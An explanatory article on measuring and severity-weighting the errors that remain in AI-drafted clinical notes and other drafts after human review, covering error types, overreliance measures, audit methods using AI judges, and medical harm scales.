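# Weighting by severity the errors left in accepted AI drafts

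## Errors that remain when a person accepts an AI draft

AI systems draft clinic notes, legal filings, code and letters, which a person reviews before use. A *draft* is any text, code or other work that an AI system produces for a person to review. The *accepted output* is the version the person signs, sends, merges or publishes, edited or not. A *residual error* is an error still present in the accepted output.

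The errors that remain in accepted AI drafts vary widely in severity. A misspelt word in a clinic note slows the next reader by half a second, while a wrong dose in the same note can put someone in hospital. Yet most studies of how people review AI output count either the errors or the flawed outputs that people let through, and both methods give the misspelling and the wrong dose equal weight. Severity weighting means grading each error by its consequences and counting the more serious ones more heavily. It matters most for judging whether people rely on AI too much, because missing one overdose is a much more serious failure than missing ten typos.

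### One clinic note, from draft to signature

Much of the evidence comes from ambient scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In an invented case, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis sees her doctor, and a complete note of the visit would contain 42 statements. The scribe's draft has 39 of them right. The doctor reads it, corrects two of the three errors but misses the third, misspells a word while retyping a line, and signs.

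Errors can be classified by type and by consequence. An error of *commission* is wrong or invented content, and an error of *omission* is needed content that is missing. A *cosmetic* error does not affect use, a *functional* error makes the output fail at part of its purpose, and a *harmful* error could hurt someone or cause them serious loss.

| In the consultation | In the draft | In the signed note | Kind and grade |
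|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate 15 mg once a week | 15 mg once a day | 15 mg once a week | Commission, harmful |
| Physiotherapy at the north clinic | South clinic | North clinic | Commission, functional |
| Penicillin allergy | Nothing | Nothing | Omission, harmful |
| Morning stiffness | "stiffness" | "stifness" | Commission, cosmetic |

The signed note is correct in forty places and has two errors, one made by the scribe and the other by the doctor.

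*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found AI-drafted notes of telephone consultations that described physical examinations. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes for 200 encounters and found 1,804 word-level changes. Medication came up in 27.3% of the coded passages, as when a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug). But clinicians also changed "right arm" to "R arm", which corrects nothing. The researchers did not check whether the edits or the final notes were accurate, so the number of edits is a poor measure of how many errors were fixed.

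The clearest examples of errors that people introduce, and of errors that everyone misses, come from an older study. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 dictated notes from the software's transcript, through a professional transcriptionist, to the physician's signature, and compared every version with the recording. The rates do not carry over to modern scribes, because the software transcribed speech rather than composing notes and the process had an extra human editor, but the mechanisms probably do. One transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him". In another note, the software dropped "PRN", meaning "as needed", from an order for the opioid oxycodone. The transcriptionist and the physician both missed the omission, and the signed note listed the drug for every four hours.

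The *survival share* is the fraction of draft errors that remain after review, measured by count or by weight. In the arthritis note, it is one in three by count. The doctor's typo is a residual error but doesn't count toward the share, because it was never in the draft. Zhou and colleagues counted 8,161 errors in the software's transcripts and 328 in the signed notes. The ratio is about 4%, which is better treated as an upper limit on the survival share, because some of the 328 may be errors that people added.

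The errors that remain also depend on who reviews the draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six physicians worked from an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five removed them, but the least experienced physician left them in. A single error is weak evidence about the effect of experience, but it shows that reviewers can accept versions of different quality from the same draft. Edited AI drafts may also contain more invented content than edited human ones. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), senior physicians judged edited AI summaries to contain somewhat more confabulation than edited physician-written summaries, by about one point on a ten-point scale, and most of it was minor.

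Physicians sometimes accept an AI draft without editing it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports editing data for 960 notes at the University of California, Davis. Physicians left 143 of these notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI scribe wrote them, and any errors in those drafts entered the record. Some of the 143 may have had no errors to fix, but we can't tell how many because the researchers did not link the editing data to their error ratings.

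### Why omissions are a separate problem

Reviewers can check an error of commission, at least in principle, because it appears on the page. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives an example from legal filings. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a database, but nothing in the filing points to a controlling precedent that the AI system missed, so the lawyer would have to redo the research to find it. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch omissions even in principle.

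Williams's argument seems too strong for clinic notes. A doctor who was in the room an hour ago may remember the allergy, and an empty "Allergies" heading is a visible gap. When the Davis physicians assessed 356 drafts of their own patients' notes, typically within four hours of the visit, they reported omissions most often, in 18% of drafts. They also reported hallucinations, meaning content nobody had discussed, in 11.5%, and real remarks wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. Williams's argument is strongest when the reviewer does not know what the draft should contain. However, the 18% at Davis covers only the omissions that physicians noticed.

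The distinction between commissions and omissions is also less clear than it looks. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that works from video as well as sound, and found 36 commissions and 10 omissions among 2,160 items of information. The scribe recorded one patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", which the researchers classed as a commission because the record makes a false statement. If the scribe had left the field blank, the error would have been an omission, but the patient would have been in much the same danger. Not every omission is important, either. The emergency department study found six omissions in 50 AI drafts, and when physicians wrote the notes for those six cases by hand, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36.

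### What severity includes and leaves out

*Severity* is how bad the consequence of an error would be if nobody corrected it, regardless of how likely that consequence is. People often include other factors when they judge severity.

The likelihood of harm is separate from its severity. If an AI-drafted note omits a penicillin allergy that the clinic's computer system lists elsewhere, the omission will probably never hurt anyone. It still belongs in the harmful grade because it could lead to a severe allergic reaction. Rating scales do not always separate likelihood from severity. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate each error from 0 to 5 by its potential for harm if uncorrected, and their top grade, "serious and imminent risk of harm", combines how bad the harm is with how soon it could happen.

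An error's priority, or how soon someone should fix it, does not always match its severity. A misspelt hospital name is cosmetic, but fixing it is urgent if the letter goes to ten thousand patients this afternoon. A wrong dose that takes effect only with next month's prescription can wait until tomorrow morning, even though it is harmful.

Detectability is the chance that someone catches the error before it does damage. Williams treats it as a measurement separate from frequency and severity, and notes that a misspelt word, a fabricated citation and a missing authority differ greatly in how easily a reader finds them. A pharmacist would quite likely question daily methotrexate, which is a reason to worry less about the outcome. It does not lower the severity, because severity is defined on the assumption that no one steps in.

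Severity also refers to potential harm, not actual harm. If the arthritis patient never receives penicillin, the omission harms nobody, but its grade doesn't change. Most of the medical studies grade errors this way. Zhou and colleagues called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interprets the note and so affect later care, even indirectly through billing or a lawsuit. Grading potential harm lets researchers work from the documents alone, without waiting months to see what happens to the patients. However, each grade is a judgement about something that has not happened, and two competent people may judge differently. *Rater agreement* is how far independent raters assign the same grade, and researchers often correct it for chance with statistics such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

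### How studies usually measure overreliance

*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that should have been corrected or rejected. *Underreliance* is rejecting or redoing output that was good. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that both are behaviors, not feelings about the AI. A doctor who thoroughly distrusts an AI scribe can still sign its notes unread at the end of a long day.

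The standard measures grew up around tasks with one right answer, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list:

- overreliance rate = pieces of wrong advice the person followed ÷ pieces of wrong advice the person received
- underreliance rate = pieces of right advice the person rejected ÷ pieces of right advice the person received

If an AI system gives wrong advice in 20 cases out of 100 and the person follows it in 8 of those, the overreliance rate is 40%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 13 report overreliance and 8 report underreliance. A known weakness of the rate is that it doesn't distinguish people misled by the advice from people who would have made the same mistake unaided, so most of the experiments have people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. Researchers can then measure how often people who started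 out right kept their answer despite bad advice, and how often people who started out wrong switched to good advice. People who review AI drafts rarely supply that first answer, because a tool such as an AI scribe is meant to save the doctor from writing a note.

Researchers who study how people review AI drafts usually plant an error and see whether the reviewer notices it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and the draft that followed from it. Three of the tasks each contained one planted error, which was an unsound step in one, a missing step in another and irrelevant steps in the third. Accepting the draft in any of these three tasks counted equally as overreliance, and rejecting one of the two clean drafts counted as underreliance.

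Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. Since 45% of 20 is only 9, some physicians must have edited a flawed draft but left the error in it.

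None of these measures accounts for the severity of an error. Suppose a doctor reviews ten flawed drafts, nine with a misspelt word and one with a tenfold overdose. If she corrects the nine misspellings but accepts the overdose, her overreliance rate is 10%. A colleague who corrects the overdose but accepts the misspellings has a rate of 90%. Most patients would prefer the colleague, and a measure of overreliance weighted by severity could rank the colleague as better. An unweighted rate is adequate for experiments in which the planted errors are about equally serious and the aim is to compare two ways of presenting the draft. It is misleading when errors vary in severity, as they do in ordinary work.

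### Right in forty places, wrong in two

Open-ended drafts are hard to label as simply right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative output often has no fixed correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a person may rely on a draft at the level of words, sentences or topics, and may accept one part while rejecting the next.

The doctor who signed the arthritis note used most of the draft well but missed a methotrexate error that could kill the patient. Judging the whole draft as right or wrong doesn't capture this. If a single error makes a draft wrong, then nearly every long draft is wrong, and signing one without catching every error is overreliance. If a draft is right as long as most of it is right, then this one was right, with 39 of its 42 statements correct, and rejecting it over the methotrexate would be underreliance.

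Ibrahim and colleagues suggest finer measures, including edit distance, the amount of text a person changes. Edit distance accounts for partial acceptance but not for severity. Changing "daily" to "weekly" is a one-word edit, while polishing a paragraph of social history might change fifty words. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, which suits tasks where the result comes quickly, but an allergy missing from a record may have no visible effect for years.

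The alternative is to take the individual error as the unit and list what is wrong in each accepted output. Counting the list is not enough, as two short notes about the same patient make plain:

> Note A: "Recieved flu vaccine today. Morning stifness improving."
>
> Note B: "Methotrexate 15 mg once daily. No known allergies."

Notes A and B each contain two errors. The errors in Note A would embarrass its author. Someone who acts on Note B could poison the patient because of one error and prescribe her penicillin because of the other.

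A *weight* is the number that each error of a given grade counts for in a score. A *severity-weighted score* is the sum of the weights of the errors in an output, usually divided by its length or by the number of outputs. With illustrative weights of 1 for cosmetic, 5 for functional and 25 for harmful errors, the weights sum to 2 for Note A and 50 for Note B. The choice of weights is open to dispute, and it can change which of two reviewers or systems scores better. The *break-even weight* is the value at which the two tie and beyond which their ranking reverses. If one reviewer leaves ten cosmetic errors and another leaves a single harmful one, the break-even weight for a harmful error is ten times the weight of a cosmetic one.

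## How errors are found and counted before they are graded

The scores of 2 and 50 for Notes A and B depend on someone having already found two errors in each note. Two competent teams can list very different errors in the same drafts, because each must choose what to compare the draft with, what to count, how to look for missing content, how bad a problem must be to count as an error, and whether to merge repeats. In one audit, changing only the reviewer's instructions multiplied the number of confirmed errors by more than eight.

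### What the draft is compared with

An error is a mismatch between the draft and the reference that the auditor treats as the truth. For a clinic note, the reference closest to the truth is the recording, which Zhou and colleagues used for their dictated notes. Many scribe studies use a transcript instead because it is quicker to search, but transcripts contain errors too. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* cites earlier studies that found error rates from 8.9% to 48%. For code, the reference is usually a specification or a set of tests.

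Another option is to compare the draft with an expert's version of the same document. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared AI summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original clinician's notes. This works only if the expert's version is right. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Some were omissions a sensible doctor would make in a concise note, so the figures partly reflect a strict standard. Even so, grading against an expert's note is risky. If the expert forgot a penicillin allergy that the AI draft recorded, the comparison would wrongly count the allergy as invented.

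The accepted output is an even worse reference. Comparing a draft with its signed version shows what the reviewer changed, but not the errors the reviewer missed, because those are in both versions. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 novices edited AI-drafted audio descriptions, which narrate videos for blind viewers. They did not always correct subtle inaccuracies, and the draft's wording sometimes anchored their edits.

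Even with a perfect recording, it can be unclear which statement a draft should be checked against. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues scripted five Spanish and English consultations with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes. In one, the doctor prescribed Tylenol every six hours and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both AI scribes wrote six, which matches what the doctor said but not what the patient heard.

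### What to count

Auditors can count wrong words, wrong sentences, wrong items of information or flawed documents. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used items of information, and nine of the 46 errors it counted were wrong dates of birth, each of which counted as much as a wrong drug name.

The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison between types of error. In the vendor-affiliated study by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 50 doctors checked the sentences of 450 AI-written notes for hallucinations and the sentences of the transcripts for omissions. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The last two rows below are calculated from their counts.

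| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors as a share of sentences checked | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Major hallucinations are slightly more common than major omissions as a share of sentences, but major omissions are more than three times as common per note. The results differ because hallucinations are divided by the number of sentences in the notes, while omissions are divided by the number in the transcripts, which is almost four times as large. A severity-weighted score should normally use the per-note figures, since a patient is exposed to the errors in the whole note.

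Counting flawed documents has a different drawback, because a note with one error counts the same as a note with ten. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* reports 134 errors in 20 notes that an AI system had rewritten. Speculation made up 41% of the errors but appeared in 95% of the notes. Someone who read only the second percentage could think that speculation accounted for nearly all the errors.

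### Looking for what is missing

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes and then checked the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, and 88 were omissions. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors to spot, because finding them depends on the doctor's memory. The residents had just read the script, so they probably found more omissions than a doctor would at the end of a clinic.

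The evidence that people are worse at finding omissions is mixed. In a separate study with planted errors, also by Biro's group, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The gap is large for AI reviewers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. Depending on their design, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission (chance is 50%).

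Detection of omissions improved when the AI listed the facts established in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Rewording the question to the judge did not produce usable detection. The more sensitive of two such listing methods flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. An ordinary AI judge's list of errors will therefore include too few omissions, and severity weighting cannot account for a missing allergy that is not on the list.

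Auditors also need a rule for facts that appear in the wrong place. In this benchmark, 32% of the facts in the clean clinic notes appeared more than once. If the penicillin allergy is in the plan but not under "Allergies", one auditor will call it recorded and another missing.

### The audit of three commercial scribes

The same team's *One note in three*, from August 2026, is unusually open about these choices. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Of these, 57 were recorded in Britain with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two notes per consultation, bringing the total to 565.

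Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, read each note against its transcript twelve times. On each of the first eleven passes it looked for one kind of failure, such as wrong doses or invented examinations, and on the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors in total. It also rated the importance of each candidate, and only the 5,898 rated high or medium moved on to the next step.

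Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each remaining candidate. They were told to reject a candidate if doing so was at all defensible. They agreed to keep 423 candidates and split on another 812. A third model upheld 195 of those 812, bringing the total to 618 verified findings. At least one finding appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

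The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medication. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another large group consisted of invented names and sexes. The scribes had no patient records, which a clinic's own system might have supplied. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%.

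The verified findings are probably mostly real. A physician on the team, who did not know which items had passed, upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12. The number of errors the procedure missed is unknown, because nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed, and the count excludes any error that all twelve passes missed. The researchers build evaluation tools commercially, though they used none of their own products in the study and released their prompts and findings.

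The audit examined drafts before any doctor had reviewed them, so the 31.3% reflects what a reviewer would have to catch. To measure the errors left after review, someone would have to apply the same procedure to the signed notes.

### How strict the reviewer is

Fox and colleagues also tested how much the count depended on the instruction to refute. They drew 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidates, and had Claude Opus 5 judge the candidates again from the same evidence. This time they asked it whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

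| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Depending on how the notes were judged, the same scribes had errors in anywhere from 28% to 97% of the same notes. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker raised the share of verified candidates by one percentage point, while changing the instruction raised it by 70 points. The lenient reviewer kept every candidate the strict panel had kept, plus 889 more. The share verified rose most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% to 88.5%.

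There is no agreed standard for what deserves correction, so neither end of the range is the true rate. Some evidence suggests that clinicians are closer to the lenient end. The findings that the two clinicians checked were mixed with 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be errors and graded 11 of them critical, the top grade. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

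The panel rejected 1,697 of the 2,014 candidates it rated as highly important. The audit therefore gives little support to the idea that a strict reviewer rejects only trivial errors, whose loss would hardly change a severity-weighted score. Nobody knows how much weight the 1,697 would have added, because the researchers graded severity only for the verified findings.

The threshold also determines whether a reasonable inference counts as an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to check notes from 100 consultations. When the judge had to flag every claim that nobody had stated outright, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. It fell to 9.1% when the judge could accept reasonable medical inferences and look up terms in a medical knowledge base. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. In a typical disputed case, a patient with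 burning stomach pain takes antacids, and the note says "likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease). The doctor never named the disease, but most doctors would accept the entry.

Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a company that sells clinical documentation software, argue that the second standard is the right one. Their averages can't confirm this, because a judge and a human can flag about the same number of claims without flagging the same ones. The dispute matters for severity because an unsupported diagnosis could be among the most heavily weighted errors in a note, so a literal auditor would count some sound diagnoses as serious errors, while a permissive one could accept a dangerous guess.

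The rule about repeated facts is also a threshold. The panel in *One note in three* treated a fact as recorded if it appeared anywhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of the omissions the panel had rejected, it attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule. An earlier check of 15 rejections attributed none to it, so the true share is uncertain.

In a small study, one decision about how to classify errors can change the result. In the study by Rabotin and colleagues, one interpreter left black stools out of a question about bleeding, and both scribes recorded that the patient had denied having them. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as interpreter errors that the scribe had passed on. Otherwise, the share of interpreter errors passed on would have been 45% instead of 55% for one scribe and 55% instead of 60% for the other.

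### Filtering before grading

Fox and colleagues have severity grades for 617 of their 618 findings. Of these, 476 were critical, 140 were in the middle grade and one was in the lowest. Most of the minor errors were no longer in the set when grading began, so these figures do not show that about three quarters of the errors scribes make are dangerous.

The importance filter removed 57% of the candidates. The panel then removed more, upholding 15.7% of the candidates it rated highly important and 7.2% of those it rated low. In the check of 40 rejected omissions, the most common reason for rejection was that the missing fact did not matter. Most of the errors that reached severity grading had therefore passed two tests of importance. Fox and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge how severe scribe errors are in general. For comparison, Asgari and colleagues, whose doctors went through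 every sentence, rated 44% of hallucinations and 16.7% of omissions as major.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose a batch of drafts has 60 cosmetic errors, 30 functional ones and 10 harmful ones, and a filter removes 54 of the cosmetic errors and 15 of the functional ones.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 31 |
| Share that are harmful | 10% | 32% |
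| Sum of weights (1, 5 and 25) | 460 | 331 |
| Average weight per error | 4.6 | 10.7 |

Filtering the errors by importance has tripled the share of harmful ones, although the drafts are no more dangerous than before. The sum of the weights changes less than the other figures, falling by 28% while the number of errors falls by 69%. For an audit that has filtered its errors this way, the weighted sum per note is safer to use than the severity mix or the average weight. But even the sum is too low, especially for systems that make many minor errors.

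Filtering is a reasonable way to save work when there are thousands of candidates. The auditors can keep most of the saving and still estimate the true mix if they also grade a random sample of what the filter removed.

### One error found several times

Several of the twelve passes over each note can find the same error. Fox and colleagues did not merge these repeats in their main count, which is one reason their headline figure is the share of notes affected. If three passes find the same error, the note still counts once in that share, but a severity-weighted sum would add the error's weight three times.

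To estimate the number of distinct errors, the researchers had a model group findings within each note if a single correction to the note would resolve them all. This reduced the 618 findings to about 265 errors. The researchers checked 24 of the merged groups by hand and found two borderline but none wrong. A simpler method, which merged findings with similar descriptions, gave between 352 and 529 errors, depending on how similar the descriptions had to be.

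As a rough illustration, if the audit's three grades are weighted 25, 5 and 1, the 617 graded findings total 12,601. If repeats were equally common in every grade, merging them by the first method would reduce the total to about 5,400. The simpler method would reduce it to between about 7,200 and 10,800.

If every error had the same number of repeats, all the scores would be too high by the same factor and comparisons would survive. In the audit, the repeats were uneven:

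| Type of error | Findings | Distinct errors, roughly | Sum at weight 25, before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis stated by the doctor but missing from the note | 53 | 32 | 1,325 | 800 |
| Examination recorded in a remote consultation | 42 | 13 | 1,050 | 325 |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 275 | 50 |

Before merging, the invented examinations seem almost as serious as the missing diagnoses. After merging, they have well under half the weight. The last row comes from one consultation, in which the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Notes from two scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied, and the passes reported this error 11 times in total.

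Merging can also go too far when counting the errors left after review. Suppose the arthritis patient's draft wrongly gives methotrexate as a daily dose in both the medication list and the plan. The two entries have one cause, but a reviewer who fixes only the plan leaves a harmful error in the signed note. It makes sense to count one error, record both places, and treat the error as corrected only when both are fixed.

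### What an audit needs to state

Many studies leave out details that readers need. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, reviewed 216 publications on AI summaries of medical text and found that 211 did not refer to any reporting standard. Researchers who follow the paper's own 24-item checklist explain how they made their reference summaries, who the annotators were and how they settled disagreements. They also report the thresholds they used to classify hallucinations and, if they used an AI judge, its full prompt and its agreement with human experts.

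An audit that reports severity figures should also state how many candidate errors it dropped before grading, and why. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that published a capture rate of 90.2% but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. Readers can't tell this from the figure alone. The audit should also give its rule for merging repeats and say whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing. Results should include the number of errors of each grade per note, because percentages alone don't show how many errors there were. If the audit compares drafts with accepted outputs, it should use the same procedure for both, or the effect of a change in method could be mistaken for the reviewer's work.

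Auditors should also name the kinds of error they did not look for. Fox and colleagues did not check for wrong drug and code terminology or for stigmatising language, and they list both as "not measured" so that nobody assumes there were no such errors. They also published every verified finding with its grade and the supporting passage from the transcript. Readers who disagree with a weight or a merging rule can use such a list to recalculate the score, which they cannot do from a total alone.

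## Harm scales from medicine

Medicine has many scales for grading errors. Gates, Baysari and colleagues (2019), in *Standardising the Classification of Harm Associated with Medication Errors*, found almost fifty for medication errors alone. Some have two or three grades, and others have nine or ten. More importantly, some scales grade the harm an error could do to a patient, while others grade the harm it did.

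The oxycodone order that lost its "as needed" in Zhou and colleagues' dictation study is a good test case. Someone following the signed note would give the opioid every four hours, whether or not the patient was in pain. The patient might only become drowsy, but opioids can also slow breathing until it stops.

### Clinically significant or not

On the simplest scale, the rater decides only whether an error matters clinically. O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) started with this scale in *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function*. One of the researchers read 100 published surgical case reports aloud, and eight speech-to-text systems transcribed the recordings. Two reviewers counted an error as clinically significant if it changed the meaning in a way that was not obvious at first sight and could mislead a reader about something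 that affects care. In one case, 300 mg of aspirin became 75 mg, which doesn't look wrong because doctors prescribe both doses. Depending on the system, between 30% and 68% of the transcripts had at least one significant error.

The grade depends partly on detectability, because the error must not be obvious. If a transcript gave the aspirin dose as 300 grams, most readers would notice, so the error might not count even though the dose would be lethal. Excluding obvious errors is a sensible way to find those a reviewer is likely to miss, but it is less suited to measuring severity, which depends on what happens if nobody notices.

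A yes-or-no scale also groups very different errors together. O'Kane and colleagues then graded the significant errors by potential harm on four levels: low, moderate, severe and death. Of the 849 significant errors across the eight systems, only 53 (6%) were graded severe or death. Errors in the name or dose of a medicine made up 13% of the significant errors but 40% of those 53. Someone who saw only the yes-or-no results would have no reason to check the medicines first.

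### Major or minor

Asgari and colleagues sorted errors into two grades of severity. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Omissions outnumbered hallucinations about 9 to 1 overall, but only 3.4 to 1 among major errors.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of a single error, since the doctors rated a larger share of hallucinations as major, meaning they could change a patient's care. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of the major errors, and a reviewer who checked only for invented content would miss all of those.

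The ratio of 3.4 to 1 is an average over 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. Most of them tested a different prompt or workflow for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and in one of them clinicians wrote the notes. The balance between the two kinds of error changed a great deal from one experiment to the next:

| Experiment | Major omissions | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| The model listed the facts first, then wrote the note | 47 | 25 |
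| Structured prompt with detailed style rules | 10 | 1 |
| Output in fixed fields, after several revisions of the prompt | 0 | 2 |

The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular scribe. A developer can apparently remove most major omissions by rewriting the prompt, and another product may produce a different mix of errors.

All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe, when they wrote the paper. Two outside doctors checked each note, for £5 a note, but senior clinicians at the company reviewed the labels and settled disagreements. The company benefits from a low count of major errors, so its claim to have beaten published error rates for human note-takers deserves some caution. The ratio of omissions to hallucinations is probably more reliable, because the company has no obvious reason to prefer one kind of error to the other.

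The major grade covers errors as different as a blood test done a week late and a fatal overdose, because both change a patient's management. Asgari and colleagues therefore gave the major errors a second, finer grade that combined severity with likelihood.

### Grades from 0 to 5

Taylor and colleagues had the Davis physicians grade errors from 0 (a negligible risk to the patient, the physician or the health system) to 5 (a serious and imminent risk of harm). In the version published in April 2026, 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error graded 4 or 5, and there were 23 such errors in all.

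| Type of error | Drafts affected | Graded 4 or 5 | Share graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 7 | 11% |
| Hallucination | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Real remark wrongly included or attributed | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Omissions were the most common type, but hallucinations produced more errors in the top two grades, by nine to seven. That lead could easily be chance. The pattern is more believable because a hallucination was about twice as likely as an omission to get a high grade, and in Asgari and colleagues' data it was 2.6 times as likely to be major. The two teams used different scales, scribes and raters. They disagree about which type does more harm in total mainly because the Davis physicians reported far fewer omissions for each hallucination. Asgari and colleagues' doctors checked the transcript sentence by sentence, whereas the Davis physicians relied on memory.

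Taylor and colleagues left the grading to each physician's judgement and published examples of the errors at each grade. Some are hard to rank without knowing the patient:

- Grade 2: the note listed an anxiety drug for the patient that was really her spouse's.
- Grade 3: the note wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone.
- Grade 4: the plan gave an improper dose of a medicine.
- Grade 5: the note left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

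A missing scan may be trivial for one patient and vital for another, and the treating physician is well placed to know which. But only one physician graded each draft, so a high grade may reflect either a serious error or a strict rater. Taylor and colleagues warn that scores could vary between institutions and departments. The physicians also volunteered to try the scribe, and most graded fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

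The published examples include two errors given the lowest grade, 0, one of them advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave. But the results put grade 0 in the same row as drafts with no error of that type. The error rates therefore leave out errors that a physician noticed but judged negligible. Cosmetic errors are the most likely to be left out, which makes the remaining errors look more serious on average.

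Taylor and colleagues also combined the grades into a quality score out of 4, deducting 0.2 for each point of severity in each of the four error types. Two thirds of the drafts scored 4. A draft whose only error is grade 5 scores 3, and so does a draft with a grade 3 omission and a grade 2 hallucination, though most patients would probably not consider the two equally safe.

Because the physicians graded drafts, the study doesn't show which errors remained in the signed notes. Serious errors appeared in 5.3% of drafts, and physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. If physicians left dangerous drafts unedited as often as harmless ones, about 0.8% of notes entered the record with a serious error and no edits. They presumably edit dangerous drafts more often, which would make 0.8% too high. But a physician can edit a note and still miss the serious error, so the share of all signed notes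 with one could be higher.

### Scales for harm that has already happened

Hospitals use more detailed scales for reporting incidents. When something goes wrong, a staff member files a report that includes a grade for what happened to the patient.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes standard forms for such reports. In a revision of its hospital form, AHRQ (2012) reduced the harm levels to severe, moderate, mild and none. It also moved duration to a separate question, where harm that lasts a year or more counts as permanent. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission has used a form with the same level names and these definitions:

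- severe harm: an injury that interferes significantly with the patient's functional ability or quality of life
- moderate harm: an injury that affects either of them, but less than that
- mild harm: minimal symptoms or loss of function, or an injury that means only extra treatment, monitoring or time in hospital

On the Oregon form, staff grade the harm that remains after someone has discovered the incident and tried to limit the damage. AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2019* also reports "residual harm", which means harm left in the patient, not errors left in a document. If the oxycodone patient stops breathing and a nurse revives her with an antidote, she may end up with mild harm or none.

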